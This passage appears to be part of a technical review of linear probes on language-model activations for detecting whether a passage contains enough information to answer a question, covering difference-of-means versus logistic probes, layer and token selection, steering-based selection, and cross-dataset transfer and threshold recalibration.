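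This could explain why Lavi and colleagues found that a logistic probe transferred worse than a difference of means on most of their datasets, but it doesn't prove that this is the reason in Llama or Gemma. The last row shows that the correction helps if the quiet coordinate is the one that carries over. To know whether the explanation is right, we would need to check whether the class differences that survive a change of dataset lie mainly along high-variance directions. Lavi and colleagues don't report such a test.

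A pattern like the one in the example occurs in real models. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) fitted both kinds of probe in four models, using medical questions in textbook prose, and tested them on other styles of writing. The probes performed about equally on most styles. On clinical notes, whose telegraphic shorthand is furthest from textbook prose, difference of means was better in all four models, by 0.07 AUROC on average. The paper suggests that the logistic probe fit the textbook style too closely, but it did not test this explanation.

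The example also shows why a study should say whether it standardised the activations before taking the difference of means. If we divide each coordinate by its standard deviation over all the examples, take the difference of means and convert back to the original units, the weights become roughly (0.24, 2) and the accuracy on the original data rises from 69% to 84%. When the coordinates are uncorrelated, standardising gives most of the benefit of the covariance correction. Lavi and colleagues' formula uses the raw activations.

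### Scores within each dataset

Lavi and colleagues compared the two kinds of probe on SQuAD 2.0, RepLiQA, Natural Questions and MuSiQue. They drew 4,000 examples, half of them unanswerable, from each dataset and used 1,200 for training, 800 for validation and 2,000 for testing. In every prompt, they told the model to reply "unanswerable" if the passage didn't contain the answer. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the answerable and unanswerable classes. A classifier that labelled every example unanswerable would score 33. The columns headed "answers" show how well the model's own replies separated the classes.

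| Dataset | Llama-3-8B: answers | Llama-3-8B: difference of means | Llama-3-8B: logistic | Gemma-3-12B: answers | Gemma-3-12B: difference of means | Gemma-3-12B: logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.9 | 82.7 | 83.6 | 80.3 | 84.2 | 85.9 |
| RepLiQA | 68.1 | 96.4 | 98.1 | 62.3 | 89.0 | 98.0 |
| Natural Questions | 75.1 | 78.6 | 81.4 | 80.8 | 80.6 | 83.2 |
| MuSiQue | 69.6 | 77.1 | 83.0 | 79.2 | 75.9 | 83.8 |
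| Average | 72.2 | 83.7 | 86.5 | 75.7 | 82.4 | 87.8 |

The logistic probe scores higher than difference of means in all eight comparisons. With 2,000 test questions, a score near 80 is uncertain by nearly 2 points either way, so the small gaps on SQuAD 2.0 may be chance, but those on MuSiQue and on RepLiQA with Gemma are too large to be chance. Gemma's own answers do as well as difference of means on Natural Questions and better on MuSiQue, so on these two datasets only the logistic probe improves on asking the model.

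The two probes differ in more than their fitting method. Lavi and colleagues fitted the logistic probe on all 2,000 training and validation examples, but computed the class means from only the 1,200 training examples. They also chose the layer and token for their direction by its effect on abstention, and the classes may be easier to separate elsewhere. They don't specify which layer they used for the logistic probe. They took that baseline from Slobodkin and colleagues, who used the last layer, whereas their own directions come from near the middle. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap.

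Sadeghi and Becker isolate the effect of the covariance correction, though for other properties. Their first obstacle is that Σ has no inverse when there are fewer examples than coordinates. The 1,200 training examples of Lavi and colleagues, for instance, can vary around their class means in at most 1,198 independent directions, while an activation in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 coordinates. In the remaining directions the measured variance is zero, and the correction would have to divide by it. Sadeghi and Becker therefore use

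w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ δ

where I is the identity matrix, so that λ adds the same amount of variance in every direction. A very large λ gives back the plain difference of means. A very small one favours directions in which the training examples of each class hardly vary at all. Such a direction separates the training data perfectly, but new examples will vary along it.

They fitted this family of probes to true and false answers, and to positive and negative reviews, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-IT, keeping the layer and training examples the same for every λ. On new examples, the best probes, with λ close to the average variance per coordinate, reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the plain difference of means reached only 0.60 to 0.89. The correction alone can therefore improve a probe substantially. Difference of means seems to perform better without it for sufficiency.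 Lavi and colleagues' directions have validation AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.99, perhaps because they searched many layers and tokens for a good direction.

### Arguments for difference of means

Difference of means classifies less well than logistic regression on the dataset it was fitted to, but Marks and Tegmark argue that it better estimates the direction along which the model represents a feature. Suppose the model represents sufficiency along one direction and, say, passage length along another, and the two directions aren't at right angles. Variation in length then affects the sufficiency score. A logistic probe tilts away from the length direction to reduce this effect. This makes it more accurate but moves it away from the sufficiency direction. The difference of means recovers the sufficiency direction because length cancels out.

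The cancellation depends on the other feature being unrelated to the label. If θ_u is the direction for missing information and θ_f the direction for the other feature, then

δ = θ_u + c θ_f

where c is the average of the other feature among unanswerable examples minus its average among answerable ones. Length would give c = 0 in a well-built dataset. Relatedness between question and passage, the obvious shortcut in Natural Questions, probably would not, so the direction would point partly along relatedness. Logistic regression offers no protection either, since it will use any cue that helps to predict the label.

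Marks and Tegmark tested their argument on simple true and false statements in Llama-2 models. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, difference of means and logistic regression were about equally accurate as classifiers on other datasets, but their directions differed in how strongly they changed the model's answers. In Llama-2-13B, adding the difference-of-means direction fitted to statements about cities moved the model's output for false Spanish translations 77% of the way to "true", while the logistic direction moved it 13%. In the 70B model the gap was much smaller, at 58% and 55%. When the test data came from the same dataset as the training data, they applied the covariance correction to the difference of means, since they could expect the noise to stay the same.

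Belrose (2023), in the EleutherAI post *Diff-in-Means Concept Editing Is Worst-Case Optimal*, gives an argument that allows for labels that don't match the model's own concept. Suppose a later part of the model reads the concept off the activation as β · h + α, with β unknown, and assume only that this readout predicts the researcher's labels better than a constant would. Then β · δ must be positive. Otherwise, the readout would on average score the unanswerable examples no higher than the answerable ones, and a constant would predict the labels at least as well.

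Adding a direction u to the activation changes the readout by β · u. This change always has the right sign if u points along δ, but for any other u, some permissible β gives it the wrong sign. In the two-coordinate example, the model's readout might have weights β = (2, −0.5), which satisfy the assumption because β · δ = 1.5. Adding δ then raises the readout by 1.5, but adding the corrected weights (0.25, 4) lowers it by 1.5. Difference of means is therefore the safest choice if we know nothing else about β.

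The argument assumes that the model's readout is linear, and it guarantees only the sign of the change, which could be tiny. Most importantly, it is about changing activations, not classifying them. Belrose notes that difference of means has also been robust for reading concepts from new kinds of data, but doesn't explain why. So neither argument proves that a difference-of-means probe for sufficiency should transfer better than a logistic one.

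### What the weights do not identify

A probe can give a large weight to a coordinate only because it cancels noise in another coordinate, so the weights don't show where the model stores sufficiency. Suppose coordinate A rises by 1 when the answer is missing, and A and B rise equally with passage length. Length is independent of the label and contributes a standard deviation of 1 to each coordinate, and A also has noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. A alone classifies with 69% accuracy. Subtracting B removes the effect of length and raises accuracy to over 99%. The best weights are therefore (1, −1), even though B alone carries no information about sufficiency.

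Correlated coordinates can also make the weights arbitrary. If two coordinates always have the same value, the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) produce identical scores, however much data is used. The L2 penalty selects (0.5, 0.5) only because that vector is the shortest. Having too few examples has a similar effect. With 1,200 examples and 4,096 coordinates, one could add at least 2,897 independent directions to the weights without changing the difference between any two training scores. Difference of means and penalised logistic regression (on standardised activations) both avoid adding these directions, but this follows from how the methods work and isn't evidence about whether the model uses them.

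One remedy, from brain imaging, is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the activations. The result, called the activation pattern, describes how the activations change as the score changes. For A and B, the pattern is proportional to (1, 0), so it no longer includes B. In the earlier example, multiplying the weights (0.25, 4) by the within-class variances (4, 0.25) gives (1, 1), the difference of means.

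*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) made this comparison for 150 logistic probes in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, fitted to 25 reasoning tasks at three layers. It measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The median cosine between the pattern and the difference of means was 0.99. The median between the pattern and the weights was 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen, which correspond to angles of about 73 and 77 degrees. The weights also varied more with the choice of training questions. A large angle between the weights of two logistic probes is therefore weak evidence that the model represents two different things.

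A direction can classify well without containing all the information about the label. If we remove the component along (0.25, 4) from every activation in the two-coordinate example, a new linear probe can still reach 59% accuracy. If we remove the component along (1, 1) instead, the class means coincide and a linear probe can do no better than chance.

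## Choosing the layer and token position

The same labelled examples give a different direction at every layer and token position, and a probe uses only one of them. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has 32 layers, so the last five tokens of the prompt alone give 160 candidates. Researchers mostly agree on which token to use, but they choose the layer in at least four ways. In one study of unanswerable questions, choosing the layer a different way changed the conclusion for two of the six models.

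### The token

In models such as Llama and Gemma, attention brings information to a token only from earlier tokens. The passage usually comes before the question in the prompt, so the activation at the word "whales" in the treaty paragraph can't depend on whether the question is about what the treaty prohibited or what it was called. An activation at a token inside the question can depend on the whole passage, but only on the part of the question up to that token. Only activations at the very end of the prompt can depend on both the whole passage and the whole question.

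A chat model has several such tokens, because its template adds a marker that ends the user's turn and a few tokens that open the model's turn. Lavi and colleagues compute a candidate direction at each of them. These tokens are the same in every prompt, so any difference in their activations between two prompts must come from the text before them. *Knowing When Not to Answer* uses only the last token of the prompt. So does *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026), whose probe predicts whether the program Qwen3-4B-Instruct is about to write will pass its tests.

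A drawback of the last token is that its later-layer activations also reflect the model's upcoming output, since the model computes its first output token from them. Lavi and colleagues ask for the word "unanswerable" in their prompts, so a probe could do well just by detecting that this word is coming. That can't fully explain their results, because their difference-of-means probe beat the model's own replies in six of eight comparisons.

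Probing after the model has written some reasoning doesn't seem to work better than probing at the end of the prompt. In *Binary Context Sufficiency in Hidden States*, Uyar gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct questions that each need two supporting paragraphs. Each question came with four contexts, two with both paragraphs and two with one of them replaced by an unhelpful paragraph. The model wrote two short reasoning steps, and Uyar fitted probes at the end of the prompt and after each step. On questions that the model couldn't answer without a context, the AUROCs were 0.958, 0.951 and 0.952. The difference between the first and the last is small enough to be chance, and a probe at the end of the prompt needs no generated text.

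Uyar also tested a classifier that uses only TF-IDF measures of word overlap, which reached 0.815 on the same questions, well below the probe. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, however, the probe reached 0.804 at the end of the prompt, about the same as the overlap classifier's 0.806. The probe's advantage over surface cues therefore depends on the model, even when the data are nearly the same.

A probe can also use activations averaged over many tokens instead of a single token's. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does this, which makes sense for a behaviour that may appear anywhere in a text. For sufficiency, most of the average would come from passage tokens that precede the question. Suppose a prompt has 200 passage tokens followed by 10 tokens whose activations differ by 1 between the classes. Averaging over all 210 shrinks the difference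 to about 0.05. Random variation between tokens shrinks too, but the passage's topic affects nearly all of its tokens, so its effect stays in the average.

If the question came first, the passage tokens could reflect their relevance to it, and averaging activations across tokens might work much better. *Knowing When Not to Answer* stored averaged activations but used the last token throughout, so it doesn't show which works better for sufficiency. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes that reading only the last token at two fixed layers can discard earlier information that predicts the outcome.

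### Four ways to choose the layer

The simplest rule is to fix the layer in advance. Slobodkin and colleagues used the last one. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, used layers 20 and 31 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 because sparse autoencoders already existed for those layers. (A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set.)

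Fixing the layer in advance avoids choosing one that fits noise in the data, but that layer may be a poor one. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) fitted probes for bias in text at every layer of GPT-2 Small and BERT-base. On its harder data, the best layer always beat the last, by 0.9 to 6.0 AUROC points. The best was often layer 1 or 2, which the paper attributes to individual words that reveal the bias. Sufficiency depends on how two pieces of text fit together, so there is little reason to expect a probe to find it that early.

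A more common rule is to choose the layer that classifies best on held-out examples. Uyar does this with a separate validation set. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* uses cross-validation within the training data and takes the earliest layer with the highest AUROC.

Comparing directions from several datasets usually requires using the same layer for all of them. *Knowing When Not to Answer* uses the layer with the highest average AUROC across datasets, scoring each dataset with a probe fitted and tested on it. The average includes the datasets later used to test transfer, so their labels affect the choice of layer even though they aren't used to fit the transferred probe.

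Lavi and colleagues' rule ignores classification and goes only by how much a direction increases abstention.

### The steering score

Let v be the difference of means at one layer and token. For each validation example, Lavi and colleagues replace the activation h at that place with h + v, let the rest of the network run, and record the probability that the next token is "un", the first token of "unanswerable" in both of their models. The candidate's steering score is

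ψ = (1/K) Σ [log pᵢ − log(1 − pᵢ)]

where pᵢ is that probability for the i-th of K examples. The expression in brackets is the log-odds of "un". It is 0 when the probability is 0.5, about 2.2 when it is 0.9 and about −2.2 when it is 0.1. The model without any addition has the same average log-odds whichever candidate we are testing, so ranking candidates by ψ is the same as ranking them by how much they raise it.

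Here is a comparison of two layers with invented probabilities.

| Validation example | Layer A: probability of "un" | Layer A: log-odds | Layer B: probability of "un" | Layer B: log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the treaty was called (unanswerable) | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| When the NBA added the three-point line, with the soccer paragraph (unanswerable) | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
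| What the treaty prohibited (answerable) | 0.20 | −1.39 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Average | | 0.73 | | 1.03 |

The rule selects layer B. With layer A's direction added, the model would most likely behave correctly, abstaining on the two unanswerable questions and answering the third. With layer B's direction, it would most likely abstain on all three. The steering score counts abstention on an answerable question as a success because the labels are used only to compute v, not to judge its effect.

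The score also doesn't use the projections that the probe later uses to classify, so a direction could push every prompt strongly towards "un" even if the two classes overlap heavily along it. The length of v affects the score too, because Lavi and colleagues add the whole difference of means at this stage. A layer where the class means are far apart gets a bigger push, even if the examples within each class are so spread out that the probe there is mediocre.

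Log-odds have no upper limit, so a few extreme examples can decide the result. Raising one probability from 0.99 to 0.9999 adds 4.6 to that example's log-odds. This raises a three-example average by 1.5, which is more than either layer's score in the table. Lavi and colleagues use 800 validation examples for each dataset, so one example matters much less, but a group of near-certain ones could still have a large effect.

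Other work suggests that the best direction for producing an output differs from the best one for detecting a property. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, studied impossible maths and code problems, such as computing the cotangent of −540 degrees, in models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. The direction that separated possible from impossible problems was only partly aligned with a second direction, defined by whether the model's behaviour showed awareness of the impossibility. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* cites a stronger case from Nadaf (2026). In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, adding a vector steered the output even though three methods had failed to decode the answer from that vector. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* accordingly selects its detection layer separately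 from its steering layers.

Choosing by steering score could still filter out some shortcuts that a classification score would reward. Passage length, for example, may separate the training classes very well, but there is no obvious reason why adding a direction that tracks it should make the model say "unanswerable". This filtering may partly explain why Lavi and colleagues' directions transfer well. To test this, we would need to take difference-of-means directions from the same models, select one by steering and another by validation AUROC, and compare them on new datasets. Lavi and colleagues compare their directions only with a logistic probe, which differs in more than the layer.

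They also tried combining two directions from different layers and tokens, by adding the projection scores of the two with the highest steering scores. Averaged over all pairs of training and test datasets, F1 rose from 72.6 to 73.3 with the original thresholds, and from 82.3 to 82.5 with thresholds set on each test dataset. The second direction evidently adds little. But both were chosen by steering score, so we can't tell from this whether a direction chosen for classification would have added more.

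### Where the selected layers fall

For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the steering score selected layer 16 of 32 and the last prompt token on all four datasets. For Gemma-3-12B-IT, which has 48 layers, it selected layer 26 for RepLiQA and layer 27 for the other three. It again selected the last token, except on MuSiQue, where it selected the fourth from the end. A change at that position can affect the output only if later tokens attend to it. Lavi and colleagues relate the selection of middle layers to earlier findings that low layers mostly process words and high layers mostly process the specific task. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also found that their probe for whether a model will answer correctly stopped improving in the intermediate layers.

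Heindrich and colleagues fitted probes to SQuAD 2.0 and tested them on other kinds of questions, including short sets of equations in which the value of a needed variable might be missing. The probes generally did better on other datasets at layer 31 than at layer 20, especially on the equations. But when the researchers searched layer 20 for features using the equations themselves, they found good ones. The information was therefore available at layer 20 too, but not along the direction fitted to SQuAD 2.0. So the best layer for one dataset is not always the best for finding a direction that several datasets share.

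O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed sweep over layers in *A Single Direction of Truth*, for the related task of detecting unsupported claims. An "observer" model processes a source text and a continuation that another model may have written. A logistic probe on the observer's activation at the final full stop then classifies the last sentence as supported or not. A sufficiency probe, by contrast, is applied before there is any answer to check.

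For the news data, O'Neill and colleagues had GPT-4.1 models replace a sentence in an article's summary with either a faithful one or one containing a made-up detail. They also built ContraTales, a set of 2,000 short stories whose last sentence may contradict the first. For example, a man who has been bald for ten years goes for a haircut. On the CNN/Daily Mail data, the probe in Gemma-2-9B reached an F1 of 0.98 by layer 17 and stayed above 0.95 through layer 37. ContraTales was harder. The best scores in the same sweep were about 0.70 for the 9B model and 0.84 for Gemma-2-27B. In most models, scores rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle or later ones and then levelled off.

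This plateau, which O'Neill and colleagues take as support for a single direction, is weaker evidence than it looks because they fitted a new probe at each layer. Twenty probes with the same F1 could have quite different weights. A direction might well persist from one layer to the next, since each layer only adds to the residual stream, but showing this would require testing the probe from layer 17, say, at layer 30 without refitting it.

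At layer 20, a probe trained on one news dataset performs almost as well on another, while a classifier based on word overlap falls from 0.78 to 0.42. Across a million stretches of unrelated text, a probe consistently gave its lowest scores to repetitive passages. A faithful summary repeats its source more than an invented one does, so the direction may partly measure repetition. Consistent with this, steering Gemma-2-2B's activations away from "unsupported" raised the share of repetitive summaries to 84%.

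The choice of layer also limits what O'Neill and colleagues can conclude about where the signal comes from. They attribute it to a few "late-layer" MLP sublayers, mainly in layers 7 to 9 of Gemma-2-9B. But they traced it from a probe at layer 10, and later layers can't affect activations there. Layers 7 to 9 are late relative to that probe but early in the model, where probes still work at layer 37.

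### When the layer changes the conclusion

*Knowing When Not to Answer* first used four datasets: two of maths problems, SQuAD 2.0, and one of questions nobody can answer. The paper later added MuSiQue and a second set of unanswerable general questions. Averaging over six datasets instead of four changed the common layer in three of the six models, from 20 to 29 in Qwen3.5-9B, from 26 to 31 in Granite-4.1-8B, and from 32 to 31 in Gemma-4-12B.

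At the original layers, probes transferred between maths and SQuAD 2.0 with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.94 across both directions. At the new layers, the range was 0.38 to 0.94. An AUROC of 0.38 means that the probe tends to score answerable questions above unanswerable ones, so the worst result went from moderate transfer to a reversed ranking, even though the datasets and fitting method were the same.

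The authors had also fixed a rule for "dissociation", their term for transfer too weak to support a shared signal. A model met the rule if its average cross-dataset AUROC was 0.65 or lower, or at least 0.20 below its within-dataset average. At the common layer for the original four datasets, four of the six models met the rule, two of them only narrowly. The authors then chose a layer for each training dataset using that dataset alone, and all six models met the rule, so the verdict changed for two of them.

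| Model | Common layer: AUROC across datasets | Common layer: drop from within-dataset AUROC | Layer from training data only: AUROC across datasets | Layer from training data only: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.834 | 0.145 | 0.766 | 0.213 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.808 | 0.153 | 0.720 | 0.244 |

The stricter rule suits someone who has labels for one kind of question and wants to use the probe on another. The common layer is suitable for comparing several directions at the same place in the network, but it gives a more favourable estimate of transfer because it was chosen partly using the test datasets. A claim that a direction does or doesn't transfer is incomplete without the rule used to choose the layer.

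The layer may matter so much because scores within a dataset often change very little with depth, while transfer can change a lot. In Di Cicco's sweep over layers 29 to 36 of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the cross-validated AUROC ranged only from 0.873 to 0.878. *Knowing When Not to Answer* also fitted probes to all but one type of question and tested them on the type left out. In the four smaller models, only one to four layers came within 0.02 of the best transfer score. If many layers score nearly the same within the datasets, a small change in the data can change which layer is chosen, and transfer can then rise or fall sharply.

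The choice of layer doesn't always matter this much. For each style of writing, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* tested its medical probes at the layer that did best on that style's test examples. A median of eight layers had confidence intervals that overlapped the best layer's, so several other layers might have given similar results.

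### The bias from reporting the best layer

Trying every layer on the test set and reporting the highest score overestimates performance on average. Suppose probes at 32 layers all have a true AUROC of 0.80, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest of the 32 scores will be about 0.84 on average. In practice the errors are far from independent, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and all the probes are scored on the same test examples, so the bias is usually smaller.

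The score inflation from choosing a layer on the test data varies widely between studies. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) compared the best of twelve layers with a layer chosen on other data and found an average difference of 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which probes networks trained on brain recordings, found an average of 0.034 and a maximum of 0.191. In 9 of its 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the network's output when chosen on the test data but did worse than the output when chosen on validation data.

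*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports negligible bias for probes of answer correctness, with differences of +0.005 in Qwen2-7B and −0.026 in GPT-2-Large. These results offer limited reassurance about layer selection because the comparison it describes varies the number of dimensions the probe uses and doesn't isolate the choice of layer.

Nested validation solves this problem by making the choice of layer part of the training. Di Cicco sets aside 20% of 444 programming tasks as a test set and divides the rest into five parts. For every layer and several penalty strengths, Di Cicco fits probes to four parts and validates them on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been used for validation once. Di Cicco then fits a probe to all the training data, using the layer and penalty strength with the best average score, and tests it once on the 20%. Repeating the whole procedure with 50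 random splits gives an average AUROC of 0.881.

Over those 50 splits, the procedure chose layer 30 sixteen times, layer 29 thirteen times and layer 33 eight times, with the rest spread over the other five layers. The 0.881 is therefore an estimate for the whole procedure, including its choice of layer, and not for layer 30. The choice also varied enough that we shouldn't read much into a "best layer" from a single split. Di Cicco searched only the last eight layers, so an earlier one might have done as well.

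*Knowing When Not to Answer* addresses the problem with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of attempts. With up to 49 layers to choose from, the p-value must be below 0.05/49, or about 0.001. The paper applies this to its weakest headline score, an AUROC of 0.686 on 423 examples, from a probe trained on conversations. The p-value is about 2 × 10⁻¹³, so the search over layers can't plausibly have produced that score from pure noise. But the correction doesn't measure how much the search inflated the score, and a true value of 0.65 would also pass the test easily.

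The paper also argues that choosing the best layer can't explain weak transfer, because that choice can only make transfer look better. This is right for the probes tested on a question type left out of training, because the paper reports their results at whichever layer transferred best. It doesn't apply to the 0.38 between maths and SQuAD 2.0. The paper chose that layer for its scores within datasets, so another layer might have transferred better.

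## Testing the probe on other passage-based datasets

A probe that does well on held-out SQuAD 2.0 questions may be detecting missing information, or only patterns specific to SQuAD 2.0. To find out which, researchers fit a probe on one dataset, freeze it and test it on others. They set out the results in a transfer matrix, with a row for each training dataset and a column for each test dataset. The diagonal cells use the same dataset for training and testing, and the off-diagonal cells measure transfer.

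Suppose that the unanswerable questions in every dataset are unanswerable because the passage lacks the answer. The training and test datasets in an off-diagonal cell then still differ in their passages, the style of their questions and often the method of making the unanswerable examples. Of the cues the probe might learn in training, only those that the test dataset shares can help it there. Natural Questions and MuSiQue both get their unanswerable examples from a search for similar paragraphs, so a probe that measured how closely the passage relates to the question might transfer between them without checking for the answer. SQuAD 2.0 makes its unanswerable examples by keeping the paragraph and changing the question, so transfer between SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue is more informative.

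Slobodkin and colleagues reported the first transfer results of this kind in 2023. They tested each of their last-layer probes in Flan-T5-xxl, Flan-UL2 and OPT-IML on the two datasets it had not been fitted on. F1 fell but stayed well above that of the first-layer probes, which scored 48.4 at most. They concluded that the probes largely identify an abstract property rather than shallow features of one dataset. The comparison with first-layer probes is weaker evidence than it seems, because a probe could score well above them and still do no better than flagging every question as unanswerable, which gives an F1 of 57 to 82 on these test sets.

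### Lavi and colleagues' comparison

Lavi and colleagues fitted their difference-of-means direction and a logistic probe on each of four datasets and tested them on all four, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT. They first measured recall, the share of unanswerable questions that a probe flags. When the training and test datasets were the same, recall averaged about 87% for the logistic probe and 83% for the direction. On unseen datasets, it fell on average by 30.2% for the logistic probe and 7.4% for the direction.

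Recall on one class is a poor measure of transfer, though, because a probe that flags everything has perfect recall. In Llama, the direction from SQuAD 2.0 flags 80.3% of the unanswerable questions in its own dataset and 97.9% of those in MuSiQue. That looks like an improvement until one sees that it also flags 83.6% of MuSiQue's answerable questions. The direction from MuSiQue has the opposite problem, and flags only 18.5 to 37.0% of the unanswerable questions in the other three datasets. The small average drop partly comes from such gains and losses cancelling out. (The full tables give a drop of about 12 percentage points for Llama and 4 for Gemma.)

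Macro-F1 counts both classes, and on that measure the direction still transfers better than the logistic probe to SQuAD 2.0, RepLiQA and Natural Questions, by 1.8 to 11.9% depending on the model and test dataset. On MuSiQue, the logistic probe does better by 8.4 to 12.2%.

### Two ways to fail

A transferred probe can fail because its direction no longer ranks unanswerable questions above answerable ones, or because it still does but the threshold is in the wrong place. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these failures. In this invented example, a probe flags a question as unanswerable if it scores above 0.

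| Dataset | Scores of answerable questions | Scores of unanswerable questions | AUROC | Correct with threshold 0 | Correct with best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1.2, −0.8, −0.3 | 0.2, 0.9, 1.1 | 1.00 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| New, all scores higher | 0.4, 0.7, 1.1 | 1.0, 1.6, 2.1 | 0.89 | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| New, ranking lost | −0.4, 0.5, 1.2 | −0.9, 0.3, 0.8 | 0.33 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

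The probe gets half of the questions right on each new dataset, which is no better than guessing. Moving the threshold to 0.9 fixes this on the first dataset, because the probe still orders eight of the nine possible pairs correctly, but no threshold fixes it on the second.

To see which failure they had, Lavi and colleagues kept each direction fixed and chose a new threshold using the test dataset's validation examples. The next table gives accuracy for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, calculated from their recall figures for the two classes. In each off-diagonal cell, the first number uses the original threshold and the second uses the new one.

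| Direction fitted on | Tested on SQuAD 2.0 | Tested on RepLiQA | Tested on Natural Questions | Tested on MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 83% | 92%, 91% | 76%, 77% | 57%, 77% |
| RepLiQA | 81%, 81% | 96% | 76%, 78% | 59%, 75% |
| Natural Questions | 81%, 80% | 91%, 91% | 79% | 62%, 63% |
| MuSiQue | 59%, 83% | 68%, 91% | 62%, 77% | 77% |

Among the first three datasets, the original thresholds work and new ones change almost nothing. Nearly all the loss in accuracy involves MuSiQue, and a new threshold recovers most of it. The direction from SQuAD 2.0 still ranks MuSiQue's questions well, and with a MuSiQue threshold it correctly classifies 76.7% of the unanswerable questions and 77.2% of the answerable ones, about as well as MuSiQue's own direction does.

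Both answerable and unanswerable questions in MuSiQue evidently score higher than those in the other datasets. MuSiQue's contexts combine several paragraphs, and its questions take several steps to answer. The direction may therefore respond partly to difficulty or to the model's uncertainty, but Lavi and colleagues don't test this.

The matrix is easiest to read down the columns. Every direction does well on RepLiQA, so the fact that the SQuAD 2.0 direction scores 91% there and 83% on SQuAD 2.0 itself doesn't mean it is better suited to RepLiQA. The fair comparison is with the 96% that RepLiQA's own direction scores, which puts the loss from transfer at about 5 points.

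The MuSiQue row for the direction from Natural Questions looks wrong. Even after recalibration, the direction flags 71% of answerable questions and 96% of unanswerable ones. Lavi and colleagues choose the threshold closest to the ideal corner of the ROC plot, but this one is 0.71 away, the same distance as flagging questions by coin toss. If the direction ranked questions usefully, a closer threshold should exist, and they say that it separates the classes clearly. The most likely explanation is a mistake in that row's thresholds, especially as the same direction reaches 74% on MuSiQue in Gemma.

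Overall, the paper reports that recalibration gained 2.7 to 23.7%, depending on the test dataset. Recalibration also accounts for the MuSiQue exception. Averaged over the other three training datasets, the direction's macro-F1 there rises by about 17 points in Llama and 16 in Gemma, more than the logistic probe's lead. However, the logistic probe kept its original threshold.

### What a new threshold costs

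Recalibration needs labelled examples from the new dataset. Lavi and colleagues used 800 per dataset, as many as Slobodkin and colleagues used to fit an entire probe, so someone with 800 labels could fit a new direction instead of recalibrating the old one.

A threshold is only one number, though, so far fewer labels should be enough. Suppose the scores in each class follow a bell curve with the same spread, and the best possible accuracy is 77%, as on MuSiQue. If we place the threshold halfway between the average scores of 25 answerable and 25 unanswerable examples, it will typically be off by about 0.14 standard deviations, which lowers accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points. Fitting thousands of weights to the same 50 examples would be far less reliable.

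One can set the threshold for a new dataset without labels if one knows what share of its questions are unanswerable. Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, tested difference-of-means directions in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on SQuAD 2.0, RepLiQA and two versions of MuSiQue. They set the threshold at the median score of unlabelled examples from the test dataset. Accuracy averaged 82.5% within a dataset and 80.2% across datasets, compared with 71.3% when they asked the model whether the passage contained enough information. Accuracy also fell by only 2 to 3 points across datasets in the smaller Qwen2.5 models (1.5 and 3 billion parameters) and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Two of the twelve cross-dataset pairs hardly count as transfer because they are between the versions of MuSiQue. Leaving them out increases the drop in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only from 2.3 to 2.7 points.

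The median works as the threshold here because exactly half of the questions in each dataset are unanswerable. If only 100 of 1,000 questions were unanswerable, the median would still flag 500, and at least 400 of those flags would be wrong. The share of unanswerable questions in real traffic is rarely known, so somebody will probably have to label some examples.

### The result in newer models

*Knowing When Not to Answer* repeats the test between SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue on six models from 2025 and 2026, using logistic probes and AUROC. Probes trained on SQuAD 2.0 and tested on MuSiQue reach an AUROC of 0.84 for Ministral-3-8B and 0.88 to 0.90 for the other five models. In the other direction, AUROC ranges from 0.77 for Qwen3.6-27B to 0.90 for Gemma-4-31B. A misplaced threshold can't lower these scores, because AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks the examples.

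They are also better evidence than the 2023 results, because this version of MuSiQue consists of minimal pairs, in which every question appears in both classes. A probe that had learned how unanswerable SQuAD 2.0 questions are worded would score about 0.5 on these pairs. In the reverse direction, a probe fitted to the pairs could not have learned anything about question wording.

A cue based on overlap between the question and the passage could still transfer. In SQuAD 2.0, an unanswerable question often contains a name or date that the paragraph lacks, and replacing a MuSiQue paragraph may also remove a name mentioned in the question. None of these studies tests whether a classifier based on such overlap transfers as well as the probe.

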